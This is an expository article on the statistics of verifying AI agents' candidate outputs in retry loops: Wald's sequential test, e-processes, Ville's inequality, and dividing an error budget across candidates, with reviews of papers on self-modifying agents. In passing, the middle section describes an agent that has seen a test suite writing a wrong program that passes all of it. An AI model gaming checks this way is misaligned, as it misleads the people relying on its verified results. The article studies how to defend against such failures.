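Each pass multiplies Λ by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, so one failure more than cancels two passes. Five straight passes bring Λ to 57.7 and six bring it to 129.7, so a candidate that never fails needs six passes.

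| Failures so far | Accept at this many passes | Drop the candidate if it has at most this many passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | – |
| 1 | 8 | – |
| 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 |

Wald's own thresholds, 95 and 0.0505, lead to the same decisions for at least the first 50 checks.

We can calculate the average number of checks with Wald's identity. Each pass adds 0.811 to ln Λ, and each failure subtracts 1.792. By this identity, the average sum of these steps at the stopping point equals the average number of checks times the average step. For a correct candidate, the average step is 0.9 × 0.811 − 0.1 × 1.792 = 0.551. If we ignore overshoot and use Wald's thresholds, the sum ends at ln 95 = 4.55 with probability 95% and at ln 0.0505 = −2.99 with probability 5%, for an average of 4.18. The test therefore needs about 4.18/0.551 = 7.6 checks on average. For a wrong candidate, the average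 step is −0.751 and the average final sum is −2.91, which gives 3.9 checks.

Overshoot raises the true averages somewhat, to 8.5 checks for a correct candidate and 5.1 for a wrong one, calculated by adding up the probabilities of all possible paths. The extra checks reduce the error rates below their limits, so the test accepts a wrong candidate 0.75% of the time and rejects a correct one 2.2% of the time.

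Stricter limits on false acceptance require fairly few extra checks. Dividing α by ten raises the upper threshold by a factor of ten, which adds an average of 4.2 checks for a correct candidate. Wrong candidates need almost no extra checks, since the test rejects nearly all of them at the lower threshold.

A less discriminating check must be repeated many more times. If wrong candidates passed 70% of the time instead of 40%, the same calculation for a correct candidate would give about 36 checks instead of 7.6. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), which studies agents that repair plans after a verifier rejects them, measures discrimination as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates of a single query. Here, discrimination falls from 0.5 to 0.2. At zero, correct and wrong candidates are equally likely to pass, so a pass carries no information.

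The loop needs a reliable upper bound on q, the pass rate of wrong candidates, but only a reasonable guess for s, the pass rate of correct ones. If correct candidates pass only 80% of the time instead of the assumed 90%, the loop rejects about 17% of them instead of 2.2%, but false acceptances stay within the 1% limit. If wrong candidates pass 50% of the time instead of the assumed 40%, the loop accepts 3.9% of them, well over that limit.

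### In what sense the test is optimal

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with the same or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's, whether the null hypothesis or the alternative is true. The MIT notes call the result unexpectedly strong because it rules out saving checks on correct candidates by using more on wrong ones.

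In the example, the best fixed-length plan that meets the same limits runs 13 checks and accepts a candidate that passes at least 10. It accepts 0.78% of wrong candidates and rejects 3.4% of correct ones. Wald's test makes fewer errors of both kinds. It also uses 35% fewer checks on correct candidates and 61% fewer on wrong ones.

The theorem requires the checks to be independent and follow the same distribution, and each hypothesis to specify that distribution completely. It compares Wald's test only with tests whose error rates are no higher than those Wald's test actually achieves, here 0.75% and 2.2%, so a test with the full 1% and 5% error rates allowed could need fewer checks. The theorem also covers only the two pass rates in the hypotheses, so it doesn't apply to a candidate that passes 70% of the time. Finally, it covers only the average number of checks. A particular candidate may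 need many more, though the MIT notes prove that the probability of needing more than n falls exponentially with n.

The test can also run without a lower threshold, in which case it never drops a candidate and eventually accepts every correct one. Fischer and Ramdas describe a similar optimality result for this version: among tests with the same or lower false-acceptance rate, it needs the fewest checks on average for correct candidates. Its drawback in a retry loop is that it would keep checking at least 99% of wrong candidates forever.

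### From likelihood ratios to e-processes

The bound on false acceptance needs much less than the optimality theorem. In the example, the average factor for a wrong candidate is

0.4 × 2.25 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 1.

On average, the evidence for a wrong candidate therefore does not increase from one check to the next. This property is enough for the guarantee, and many quantities other than likelihood ratios have it.

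An e-value is a nonnegative number computed from the data whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. Two definitions extend this to data that arrive over time:

- A test martingale is a nonnegative running total that starts at 1 and whose average after the next observation, given the whole history, equals its present value. If that average may also be lower, it is a test supermartingale.
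- An e-process is a nonnegative running total that is an e-value at every stopping time. Test martingales and test supermartingales are both e-processes.

The central result about e-processes is Ville's inequality (Ville, 1939). If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

The proof first shows that a test supermartingale is an e-value when it stops. The supermartingale is a product M of factors L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, each with an average of at most 1 given the history before it. Given everything before the last factor, the product therefore has an average of at most the product of the earlier factors. Repeating this step for each earlier factor shows that the product of any fixed number of factors has an average of at most 1. For any stopping time, replacing every later factor with 1 freezes the product at its stopped value. The new factors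 still meet the condition, so the stopped value also has an average of at most 1. This is the optional stopping theorem in the form needed here.

Next, let the process stop when M first reaches 1/α, or after n checks if it hasn't reached 1/α by then. The stopped value is at least 1/α whenever M got there and never below zero, so

1 ≥ average stopped value ≥ (1/α) × P(M reaches 1/α within n checks).

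The probability is therefore at most α for every n, so it is also at most α with no limit on n. The first half of the proof is unnecessary for an e-process that is not a supermartingale, because an e-process by definition has an average of at most 1 at every stopping time.

The same reasoning applies when wrong candidates have different pass rates, which makes the null hypothesis composite, meaning that it allows more than one distribution. For a candidate with pass rate p, the average factor is 1/6 + (25/12)p, which is at most 1 whenever p is at most 0.4. The test therefore protects against every wrong candidate with a pass rate of 40% or less, even if the rate changes from check to check within that range. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) prove for a class of problems that includes this one that the likelihood ratio at the upper edge of the null hypothesis,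 here 40%, is the best e-value for the whole range, meaning that its logarithm has the highest average when the alternative is true.

Some null hypotheses, such as exchangeability of the data, are too broad for any useful test supermartingale, but an e-process can still exist. One way to build it is to run a separate test martingale against each distribution the null hypothesis allows and report the lowest current value. If the null hypothesis holds, this value never exceeds the martingale for the true distribution, so it is an e-value at every stopping time.

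### Evidence as winnings

Ramdas and colleagues explain these methods through betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each check at odds that would be fair if the candidate were wrong. In the example, a wrong candidate passes a check 40% of the time, so a dollar bet on a pass returns 1/0.4 = $2.50 if the check passes, and a dollar bet on a failure returns 1/0.6 = $1.67 if it fails. If the candidate is wrong, no strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100. If the gambler turns $1 into $100, the odds were probably wrong, so the candidate is probably correct.

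Wald's test corresponds to betting 90% of the gambler's money on a pass and 10% on a failure before each check. As before, a pass multiplies the money by 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, and a failure multiplies it by 0.1 × 1.67, or one sixth. If correct candidates pass 90% of the time, this split maximizes the average growth of the logarithm of the money.

Betting everything on a pass is a bad strategy here. Each pass multiplies the money by 2.5, so it still takes six passes to reach $100, and a single failure leaves nothing. Wald's test accepts 97.8% of correct candidates, but only 53% of them pass six times in a row. A rule that requires every check to pass is the same all-in bet, so it makes sense only if correct candidates almost never fail a check.

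The gambler may not know how often correct candidates pass. He can divide the money between several guesses, because an average of e-processes with weights fixed in advance is also an e-process. With half the money on a pass rate of 90% and half on 70%, seven straight passes are needed instead of six, but the total grows faster if the true rate is near 70%. He can also estimate the pass rate from the checks so far and use the estimate for the next bet. The estimate should not be too close to 0% or 100%. After three straight passes, the observed rate is 100%, and betting on that rate would risk all the money on the fourth check.

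The gambler can also recover what overshoot wastes. After five straight passes, the gambler holds $57.67. Another pass under the usual split would bring this to $129.75, although $100 is enough. Fischer and Ramdas adjust each bet so that it never pays more than the target, and use the savings to increase the other payoffs. A pass now brings the total to exactly $100, and a failure leaves $29.44 instead of $9.61. After that failure, the candidate needs two more passes instead of three. The adjusted test never accepts later than the original and keeps the same limit on false acceptance.

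### Turning p-values into e-values

Many existing tools report p-values. To combine them with other evidence, a loop can convert them to e-values with a function called a calibrator, such as 1/(2√p). Under the null hypothesis, p is often equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 1/(2√p) is then exactly 1. The simpler function 1/p is not a calibrator, because its average in that case is infinite. If the null hypothesis makes large p-values more common, the average of 1/(2√p) falls below 1.

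The conversion loses much of the evidence. A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of only 5, and reaching 100 in one step requires a p-value of 0.000025. In the earlier example of a wrong patch that passes each test with probability at most 80%, 20 straight passes gave a p-value of 0.012, which converts to an e-value of 4.7. Betting everything on each pass gives 1.25²⁰ = 86.7 from the same results. Constructing an e-value directly is usually better, but e-values converted from p-values can still be multiplied across batches of checks. Three separate batches with p = 0.01 each give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, provided that each p-value is valid given the results of the earlier batches.

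Conversely, if E is an e-value, 1/E is a valid p-value. For an e-process, 1 divided by the highest value reached so far is a p-value that remains valid however often one checks it.

### Why the loop may stop for any reason

Ville's inequality limits the probability that a wrong candidate's process ever reaches 1/α, which is 100 when α = 0.01. If the process would stay below 100 forever, no choice of when to stop can make it reach 100. The loop may therefore stop when the budget runs out, the user cancels the run or the agent thinks of a better candidate, without a stopping rule fixed in advance.

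Stopping early makes the loop accept less correct work but does not weaken the 1% limit on accepting wrong work. If the loop in the example allows at most ten checks per candidate, it accepts 0.65% of wrong candidates and 79% of correct ones, compared with 0.75% and 97.8% without the cap. The loop can also move the lower threshold at any time without weakening the 1% limit, but the 5% limit on rejecting correct work is then no longer guaranteed.

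The loop may stop at any time, but it must decide whether to count a check before it sees the result. If it discarded failures as glitches, a wrong candidate would need only six passes in total and would always get them eventually. The loop must also fix α beforehand. If it later combines the evidence with other e-values, it must use the current value of the process rather than the running maximum, which is not an e-value.

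### What each check must satisfy

Ville's inequality holds as long as each factor has an average of at most 1 given the whole history, so the checks don't have to be independent. For pass/fail checks, this condition means that a wrong candidate passes the next check with probability at most q, whatever happened before.

The loop may therefore choose its next check based on earlier results. Suppose it also has a second check that takes more compute and passes 90% of correct candidates but only 10% of wrong ones. A pass on this check multiplies the evidence by 9 and a failure divides it by 9. The loop can run the first check and switch to the second only after a pass. One pass on the first check and two on the second give 2.25 × 9 × 9 ≈ 182, which is enough to accept. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which proposes a protocol for people to verify a model's claims through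 small checks, uses this argument in its proof that false claims are rarely accepted. Its reviewer may choose checks adaptively and stop at any time, which would invalidate a test designed for a fixed number of checks.

But a bound on the average pass rate is not enough. Suppose half of all wrong candidates pass each check 60% of the time and the other half pass 20% of the time. The average is 40%, as in the example. But a candidate that has passed once is more likely to be of the first kind, so its probability of passing again is 50%, and this rises with every further pass. Wald's test with q = 0.4 would accept about 8% of these wrong candidates, not the intended 1%. With q = 0.6, the guarantee would hold, but the loop would need more checks.

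*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* treats repeated queries about one plan as independent given the plan's true status. The paper acknowledges that repeated queries may be correlated and that the verifier's error rate may differ between plans, and it includes a statistical diagnostic for such differences. The diagnostic can reveal that the assumption is wrong, but it does not provide the missing bound, which fresh checks can provide in some cases. Other methods, including Cho and Sun's, build e-processes from verifier scores and calibrate them on past data.

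### A new candidate needs new evidence

Everything so far concerns a single candidate. When the agent submits another one, the evidence starts again at 1. If the loop tests 50 wrong candidates in turn, each at the 1% level, the probability that it accepts one of them can reach

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%.

With the noisy check, where the true rate is 0.75% per candidate, it is 31%. Wald's test lowers the false-pass rate of the whole verifier, but the chance of a false pass still grows with each retry.

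Carrying the evidence over to the next candidate would not solve the problem. Suppose a correct patch has passed five checks, so Λ is 57.7, and the agent then breaks it while tidying the code. If the loop kept the old total, the broken patch would need only one pass to be accepted, which it gets 40% of the time. The combined total tests the hypothesis that all the candidates so far are wrong, so reaching 100 is evidence that at least one of them is correct, but not that the current one is.

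To keep the whole run within 1%, the loop has to test each candidate at a stricter level. If the maximum number of candidates is known to be 50, it can use 0.02% for each, which raises the number of consecutive passes required from 6 to 11.

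## Dividing an error budget among unlimited candidates

Equal shares of the error budget work only if the loop has a fixed maximum number of candidates. If the budget is split equally among 50 candidates, nothing is left for a 51st. The shares can instead shrink from one candidate to the next. For example, if the k-th candidate gets 1/(k(k+1)) of the budget, the first gets half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. These shares never add up to more than the whole budget, however many candidates the agent produces.

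### Two procedures called alpha-spending

Statisticians use the name alpha-spending for two different procedures. The older one divides an error budget among repeated looks at a single hypothesis. Committees that monitor clinical trials look at the data several times, and the methods of the 1970s required them to fix the number of looks in advance, even though a committee may decide to meet more often or slow recruitment may prolong the trial. *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) removed this requirement. The committee instead chooses a function in advance that rises from 0 at the start of the trial to the full budget, α, at its planned end. At each look, it sets the threshold so that the probability of a first false rejection at that look equals the rise in the function since the last look. The threshold depends on past looks but not on future ones.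 By the halfway point, one of the paper's functions spends less than 12% of a 5% budget, while another spends 62%.

Repeated looks at one hypothesis add less to the overall error than independent tests would, because each look includes all the earlier data. For five evenly spaced looks and a 5% budget, one of the older methods rejects the hypothesis whenever the result is at least 2.12 standard errors above zero, a p-value of 1.7%. The error rates of the five looks add up to 8.5%, but the overall error is only 5% because data that cause a false rejection at one look would often cause one at the next.

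The second procedure divides the budget among different hypotheses that arrive one at a time. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) gives the example of a project to describe 20,000 strains of genetically altered mice over about ten years. Each strain brings new hypotheses, and the researchers must decide on the first ones long before the last ones exist. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in the whole stream. To keep it below α, the researchers choose shares γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on that sum to 1, and test the k-th hypothesis at level α_k = αγ_k. Foster and Stine (2008) named this method alpha-spending. It extends the Bonferroni correction, which divides α equally among a known number of tests.

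If an agent in a retry loop tests each candidate with an e-process, Ville's inequality bounds the probability of wrongly accepting that candidate across all of its repeated checks, without a spending function. The agent therefore only has to divide its error budget among candidates.

### Why the shares protect the whole run

The guarantee has two conditions:

- Before the checks of candidate k begin, the loop fixes a share α_k. In every possible run, these shares sum to at most α.
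- Whenever candidate k is wrong, the loop accepts it with probability at most α_k, given everything that happened before its checks began.

Under these conditions, the run ends in a false acceptance with probability at most α, with no limit on the number of candidates.

For the proof, take a single k. In every history that leads to a wrong candidate k, the loop accepts that candidate with probability at most α_k. If the run ends before candidate k, it can't accept it at all. Averaging over all possible runs, which E denotes, gives

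P(candidate k is wrong and the loop accepts it) ≤ E[α_k].

A false acceptance has to happen at some k, so its probability is at most the sum of these probabilities:

P(false acceptance) ≤ E[α₁] + E[α₂] + … = E[α₁ + α₂ + …] ≤ α.

The proof holds however the agent writes its candidates. The agent may read every earlier verdict, copy parts of failed candidates or change its strategy after each rejection, and the candidates don't have to be independent. The loop may also adjust later shares based on earlier results, as long as it fixes each share before running that candidate's checks and the shares never add up to more than the total budget.

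*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proves the theorem in this form for agents that modify themselves, and describes it as a combination of established tools. Tian and Ramdas's proof is almost the same but takes the list of hypotheses as given, so it only needs each test to be valid on its own. In a retry loop, earlier results affect which hypotheses are on the list. Suppose any particular wrong program has at most a 1% chance of passing 50 random tests. An agent that has seen the tests can still write a wrong program that passes all of them. The second condition rules this out by requiring the bound to hold given the history. A test suite that the agent has learned about generally fails this condition, but fresh checks can satisfy it because the loop draws their content after the candidate is fixed.

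### The full rule

The theorem leads to the following procedure for one run with error budget α. The counter k starts at 0.

1. The agent proposes a candidate. The loop may first screen it with ordinary tests and send it back if it fails.
2. The loop freezes the candidate, so that nothing about it can change during the checks.
3. The loop adds 1 to k, reserves α_k = α/(k(k+1)) and records this before running any check.
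4. The loop sets the evidence to 1 and runs fresh checks, multiplying the evidence by the appropriate factor after each result.
5. If the evidence reaches 1/α_k = k(k+1)/α, the loop accepts the candidate and the run ends.
6. If the evidence falls too low or the checks for this candidate run out, the loop discards the candidate and returns to step 1, without ever resetting k.

The loop may abstain at any point. Candidate k gets α/(k(k+1)) of the total error budget α. Since 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1), the intermediate terms cancel when the shares are added, and the first n shares sum to α(1 − 1/(n+1)). This sum approaches α as n grows, and after n candidates the loop has 1/(n+1) of its budget left.

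Screening uses none of the error budget because the loop cannot accept a candidate at that stage. An agent can run the project's test suite hundreds of times, and only candidates that reach the fresh checks increase k. But the screening results can't count as evidence, since the agent may have tuned the candidate to those tests.

The counter must also survive interruptions. Wu and colleagues require the loop to reserve each share in durable storage before it receives any result, and to count failed and interrupted attempts. Otherwise, after a few bad results, a crash would let the candidate be tested again without using another share of the error budget. The same problem arises when the agent abstains and a user restarts it on the same task. If each restart sets k back to 0, ten restarts can raise the probability of a false acceptance to nearly ten times α.

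### What the rule costs

Suppose that every wrong program fails at least 10% of randomly generated tests, that correct programs never fail, and that α is 1%. A wrong program passes each test with probability at most 0.9, so each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/0.9, or 1.11, and a single failure reduces it to zero. Candidate k then needs

ln(k(k+1)/α) / ln(1/0.9)

passes in a row, rounded up to a whole number. This is 51 passes for the first candidate, 89 for the tenth, 175 for the thousandth and 306 for the millionth. The requirement grows slowly because evidence compounds. Ten times as many candidates call for about 100 times as much evidence, which takes about 44 more passes.

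A wrong candidate takes at most 10 tests on average, however late it appears, because the loop drops it at its first failure. If 999 wrong programs come before a correct one, the loop spends up to about 9,990 tests on the wrong ones and 175 on the correct one. Giving every candidate the full 1% error budget would cut the 175 to 44, saving about 1.3% of the total. Most of the tests in a long run therefore go to rejecting wrong programs, and protecting the run against false acceptance adds few. If the agent gets one program in 100 right, the run needs about 1,100 tests on average.

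The guarantee covers only programs that are wrong as defined by the null hypothesis. In this example, a program that fails one test in a thousand doesn't count as wrong, and it will usually pass 51 tests in a row. Ruling out failures that are ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests. If "wrong" is defined as failing at least 1% of the tests, the first candidate needs 528 passes.

The earlier noisy check passes 90% of correct candidates and 40% of wrong ones. With this check, and ignoring overshoot, a correct first candidate needs about 10 checks on average, and a correct thousandth candidate needs about 33.

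Other ways of dividing the budget favor earlier or later candidates. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, an architecture for agents that change their own prompts and tools. It gives candidate k a share of 1/(3.39 k ln²(k+1)), and these shares shrink more slowly in the long run. The constant 3.39 makes the shares sum to 1. With 2 in its place, they would sum to 1.69, and a nominal 5% budget would limit the error probability only to about 8.5%. The table gives the number of consecutive passes needed in the example with α = 1%.

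| Candidate | Shares of 1/(k(k+1)) | Sengupta's shares | Equal shares for a million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 49 | 175 |
| 10 | 89 | 94 | 175 |
| 100 | 132 | 129 | 175 |
| 1,000 | 175 | 158 | 175 |
| 1,000,000 | 306 | 237 | 175 |

Equal shares are best if the maximum number of candidates is small and known. With a maximum of 50, equal shares require each candidate to pass 81 tests. If the kth candidate instead gets 1/(k(k+1)) of the error budget, the first must pass 51 tests and the fiftieth 119. If the maximum is larger or unknown, the choice of shares makes little difference as long as tests take few resources to run.

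Statisticians usually criticize alpha-spending for its low power. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) calls the power unconvincing because later hypotheses get such small significance levels. Clinical trials need more patients to gather more evidence, but a loop that can easily generate random tests can run more of them.

More powerful methods exist, but they offer little benefit in a retry loop. Tian and Ramdas describe one that passes a test's share on to later tests whenever it rejects its null hypothesis. In a retry loop, rejecting the null hypothesis means accepting the candidate and ending the run, so there are no later tests. Another method replaces the sum of the shares with a product, as in the earlier formula for repeated tries, but this raises the first candidate's level only from 0.5% to 0.501%. Tian and Ramdas's most powerful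 method, ADDIS-Spending, saves budget on null hypotheses whose p-values suggest that they are false or that the test is overly cautious. It requires p-values that are independent or depend only on recent ones. There is no reason to expect either when an agent learns from all its earlier failures.

### Evidence belongs to one candidate

The loop still can't carry evidence over from one candidate to the next, because a combined total shows only that at least one candidate so far is probably correct. That may justify re-examining earlier candidates, but not accepting the latest one. Even a one-character change therefore creates a new candidate, which starts with evidence of 1 and gets a new share of the budget.

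If the agent returns to an earlier candidate without changing it, the loop may resume accumulating that candidate's evidence where it stopped, using the original threshold. Ville's inequality covers the candidate's whole history of checks, including any pauses. But the loop can't discard unfavorable results and retest the same candidate under the same share of the error budget.

### Giving every candidate the full budget

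A simpler policy resets the evidence to 1 for each new candidate and always accepts at 1/α. In the example, every candidate would then need 44 passes. This policy doesn't limit the probability of a false acceptance over the run, but it does guarantee something about the average time until one occurs. Suppose that all candidates are wrong. Whatever has happened before, the loop rejects each one with probability at least 1 − α, so it gets through n candidates without a false acceptance with probability at least (1 − α)ⁿ. The average number of candidates up to and including the first false acceptance is then at least

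1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … = 1/α.

With α = 1%, it takes at least 100 candidates on average to reach the first false acceptance, but the probability of one within the first 100 candidates can still be as high as 63%.

Another common way to gain power is to control the false discovery rate. This is the average of V/R, where V is the number of false acceptances and R is the number of all acceptances, with the ratio counted as 0 when R is 0. If a run stops at its first acceptance, the ratio is 1 when that acceptance is false and 0 otherwise. Its average is then the probability of a false acceptance, which is also the familywise error rate, so controlling the false discovery rate allows no more leniency than controlling the familywise error rate. The two rates differ only when a process continues after an acceptance.

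### Medical software and bio-creep

Most research on dividing an error budget among machine-generated candidates concerns processes in which each candidate is a modified version of a system. After accepting a version, the process continues by trying to improve on it. A candidate counts as wrong if it is not an improvement.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, before language-model agents existed. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration approved medical algorithms only in a fixed form and was considering letting manufacturers update them under a protocol agreed in advance. They treat the updates as a stream of hypotheses to test. Their main policy uses alpha-spending twice, to divide each test's significance level among repeated looks at the data and to divide an overall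 error budget among the tests. It limits the expected number of bad approvals within a window of time, which also limits the probability of any bad approval in that window.

The policy recovers a test's share of the error budget once the test leaves the window. With an infinite window, it never recovers the share, so the guarantee covers the whole process, but the power to approve good updates declines, a problem called alpha-death. Feng and colleagues avoided this in their simulations with a window of 15 time points and an error budget of 20%. A retry loop that recovered its shares this way would have no limit on false acceptance over the whole run.

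Feng and colleagues also simulated a policy that compares each new model only with the latest approved one, always at the 5% level, and allows a small loss of accuracy, as trials of new drugs often do. When a manufacturer submitted models that got slightly worse each time, the policy kept approving them, and the final model was clearly worse than the first at both detecting disease and ruling it out. Drug-trial researchers call this bio-creep. But when the quality of the proposed models rose and fell, the same policy gave the best average performance because it tested each model less strictly. Feng and colleagues note that the agency's own practice resembles a reset, since each new clinical trial starts with a fresh error budget.

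Bio-creep comes from comparing each version with a moving standard, so it doesn't arise when a retry loop checks every candidate against the same specification. It could affect agents that modify themselves. Sengupta's gate, for example, accepts a change if a lower bound on its benefit is no worse than a small permitted loss.

### PACE: a full budget for each change

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies the full-budget policy to agents that rewrite their own prompts. It runs the old and new prompts on the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. The evidence grows by half when only the new prompt is right and halves when only the old one is. PACE accepts the new prompt when the evidence reaches 20, which requires at least eight questions that only the new prompt gets right. This limits the probability of accepting a useless change to 5% for each candidate. As ZayxShawn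 acknowledges, the rule doesn't limit that probability for the whole run, so 100 useless candidates could lead to five false acceptances on average.

The experiments compared PACE with the usual practice of keeping any change that raises the score on a small test set, here 40 questions. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, working on school mathematics. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the agent could remove. PACE accepted only the removal of that instruction in all five runs with each of two models. The usual practice accepted three or more changes per run on average, and 30–42% of them brought no improvement on separate questions. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. In a second experiment with no large improvement available, the usual practice accepted 13–21 changes per run and PACE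 accepted fewer than one.

ZayxShawn gives two reasons for not dividing the budget among candidates. The first is that the number of tests must be known in advance, which is true for equal shares but not for shrinking ones. The second is a loss of power, for which the paper has some evidence. A version that controlled the false discovery rate missed the one real improvement entirely when the error level was 1%. With only 40 questions, a stricter threshold can make even a large improvement undetectable. These results cover three to five runs per setting, too few to show how often PACE makes a mistake over hundreds of candidates.

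### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu and colleagues divide an error budget over the whole sequence of changes. The method's name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Their method requires statistical evidence instead of a proof. The 2026 version of their paper tests shares of 1/(k(k+1)) with a total budget of 5%.

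The first experiment is small enough for the true value of every change to be calculated. A program approximates the integrals of 36 functions, and each change makes its grid finer or coarser. The score is the share of integrals that the program computes to within 0.001. Each of 2,000 simulated runs had 40 rounds. Every policy that could accept changes first screened each one on eight randomly drawn comparisons.

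| Policy | Runs that accepted a useless or harmful change | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any change that passes the screen | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Test each change at the full 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Divide 5% among all changes | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Dividing the budget eliminated the false acceptances and slightly raised the final score, but used 8.9 times as many comparisons as screening alone. (With no errors in 2,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.2%.) Testing each candidate at the full 5% did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons. When the program had to be accurate to within 0.0001, screening alone also made no errors and reached the same final score as the other two methods, with less than a third as many comparisons as dividing the budget. This experiment therefore supports properly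 testing each candidate but shows no added benefit from dividing the budget.

A second experiment used simulated changes, 30% of which had no effect. When each change was tested at the full 5% level, 3.4–4.0% of runs had a false acceptance. This is below 5%, though nothing guarantees that it will be. Dividing the budget reduced the share to 0.15–0.20%, but almost all the false acceptances it prevented were changes with no effect, which did no damage. Dividing the budget also led to fewer useful changes being accepted and a lower final score in all four settings. Runs accepted 5.0 useful changes on average instead of 5.4 when the larger improvements were worth 0.25, and 0.3 instead of 1.3 when they were worth 0.10.

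The loss was larger for small improvements because the test could use at most 512 observations. For a change that wins 55% of its comparisons with the current version, Wu and colleagues calculated that their test has a 28.7% chance of accepting it at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the level reserved for the tenth candidate. The best possible test at the tenth candidate's level, with the same number of observations, would have a 14.6% chance, so a better test could recover only part of the loss. At a 55% win rate, even the best bets increase the evidence by only about 0.5% per comparison. The tenth candidate needs evidence of 2,200, which would take about 1,500 comparisons on average, three times what the test allowed.

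This is why dividing the budget adds so many comparisons here and so few tests in the example with random tests. A correct program there gains 11% with every test, so a threshold 100 times higher requires 44 more tests. With a gain of 0.5%, the same increase requires about 920 more comparisons. Each extra candidate adds more testing when correct and wrong candidates are harder to tell apart.

Wu and colleagues also ran their method on a real image classifier, allowing two attempts. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, won 3,941 comparisons on individual images and lost 954, so the method accepted it. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate had done slightly better than its predecessor in development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the method rejected it. Testing each candidate at the full 5% would have led to the same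 two decisions. This single run shows that the method works on a real system but can't show how often it errs.

### Agents whose changes affect later tasks

SEA builds on the 2025 version of Statistical Gödel Machines, which spread its budget over a number of rounds fixed in advance. Sengupta's schedule removes that limit. A change to the agent may also alter the data on which the agent is later judged, so SEA estimates how far the change shifts the distribution of rewards and subtracts a multiple of this shift from the estimated benefit. The right multiple depends on how sensitive the environment is to the agent, which is hard to know. Sengupta leaves open whether the combined method keeps the error below the budget.

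On 52 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, SEA raised the number solved from 24 to 28 for one strong model and from 29 to 34 for another. But Sengupta left this gate out of those runs because it took too long, so the results provide no evidence about the error budget.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that change their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying model stays the same. A change may help an agent solve tasks it used to fail but make it fail others it used to solve. The paper's acceptance rule therefore requires a large enough gain on failed tasks and a small enough effect on tasks the agent already handles. Each accepted change has a lower bound on its gain, with some probability that the bound is wrong. If these probabilities sum to at most 5% over all steps, then with probability at least 95%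 the total improvement is at least the sum of the bounds. As in the theorem for retry loops, the steps don't have to be independent.

Improvement also gets harder to confirm as the agent gets better. If u is the gap between the agent's average reward and the maximum, any procedure with a low error rate and a reasonable chance of accepting a real improvement needs, in the worst case, a number of evaluations that grows at least in proportion to 1/u. Later candidates face this difficulty in addition to stricter thresholds.

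Cai and colleagues' experiment on data-science programming problems shows how many good candidates a cautious rule can miss. The agent produced 288 modifications using three methods, and the rule approved two. In further runs on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the modifications from each method appeared to meet the target, though these estimates were very uncertain. Cai and colleagues examined one rejected modification more closely and confirmed that it was a real improvement on those tasks. The rule had rejected it because the lower bound on its gain was 3.8 percentage points, below the target of 5. With more evaluations per candidate, the rule might have accepted it.

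### When each candidate gets a limited number of checks

Real loops often limit the number of checks per candidate. In the example with random tests, a program that passes 100 tests in a row has evidence of 0.9⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 37,600. Acceptance requires evidence of 34,200 for candidate 18 and 38,000 for candidate 19. With a limit of 100 tests, the loop can't accept anything after candidate 18, even a perfect program.

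Changing the shares can postpone this point but not remove it. A candidate needs a share of at least 1/37,600 to have any chance of being accepted, and a budget of 1% contains at most 376 such shares. With equal shares, the loop could therefore consider 376 candidates, each needing 100 passes.

Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Suppose every result of the checks is at most C times as likely for the actual candidate as for a wrong one. If a wrong candidate would pass with probability at most α_k, then the actual candidate passes with probability at most Cα_k. Summing over all candidates shows that the expected number of acceptances is at most Cα, even in an endless sequence of excellent candidates. For correct programs and 100 tests, Cα is again 376. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, with up to 512 observations per candidate, the only value of C that holds in general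 is 2⁵¹², so the bound gives no useful estimate of when acceptances would stop.

The limit disappears if the number of checks can grow. In the example, a loop that allows 51 tests for the first candidate and about 44 more for every tenfold increase in k can accept a correct program at any point. If each try has at least some fixed chance of producing a correct program, the loop eventually accepts a program, and with probability at least 99% that program is not wrong.

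## Checks with a proven limit on false passes

The budget rule requires an upper bound q on a wrong candidate's chance of passing the next check, and q must hold after every possible history. A false-pass rate measured on past candidates doesn't provide such a bound.

Checks that use fresh random draws have a proven limit on false passes if, for every wrong candidate, at least a share 1 − q of the possible draws reveals the error. This limit holds even if the agent submits the wrong candidate that is hardest to catch.

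The table gives the number of consecutive passes required for different values of q. These numbers are for an error budget of 1%, divided into shares of 1/(k(k+1)), and a loop that drops a candidate at its first failure.

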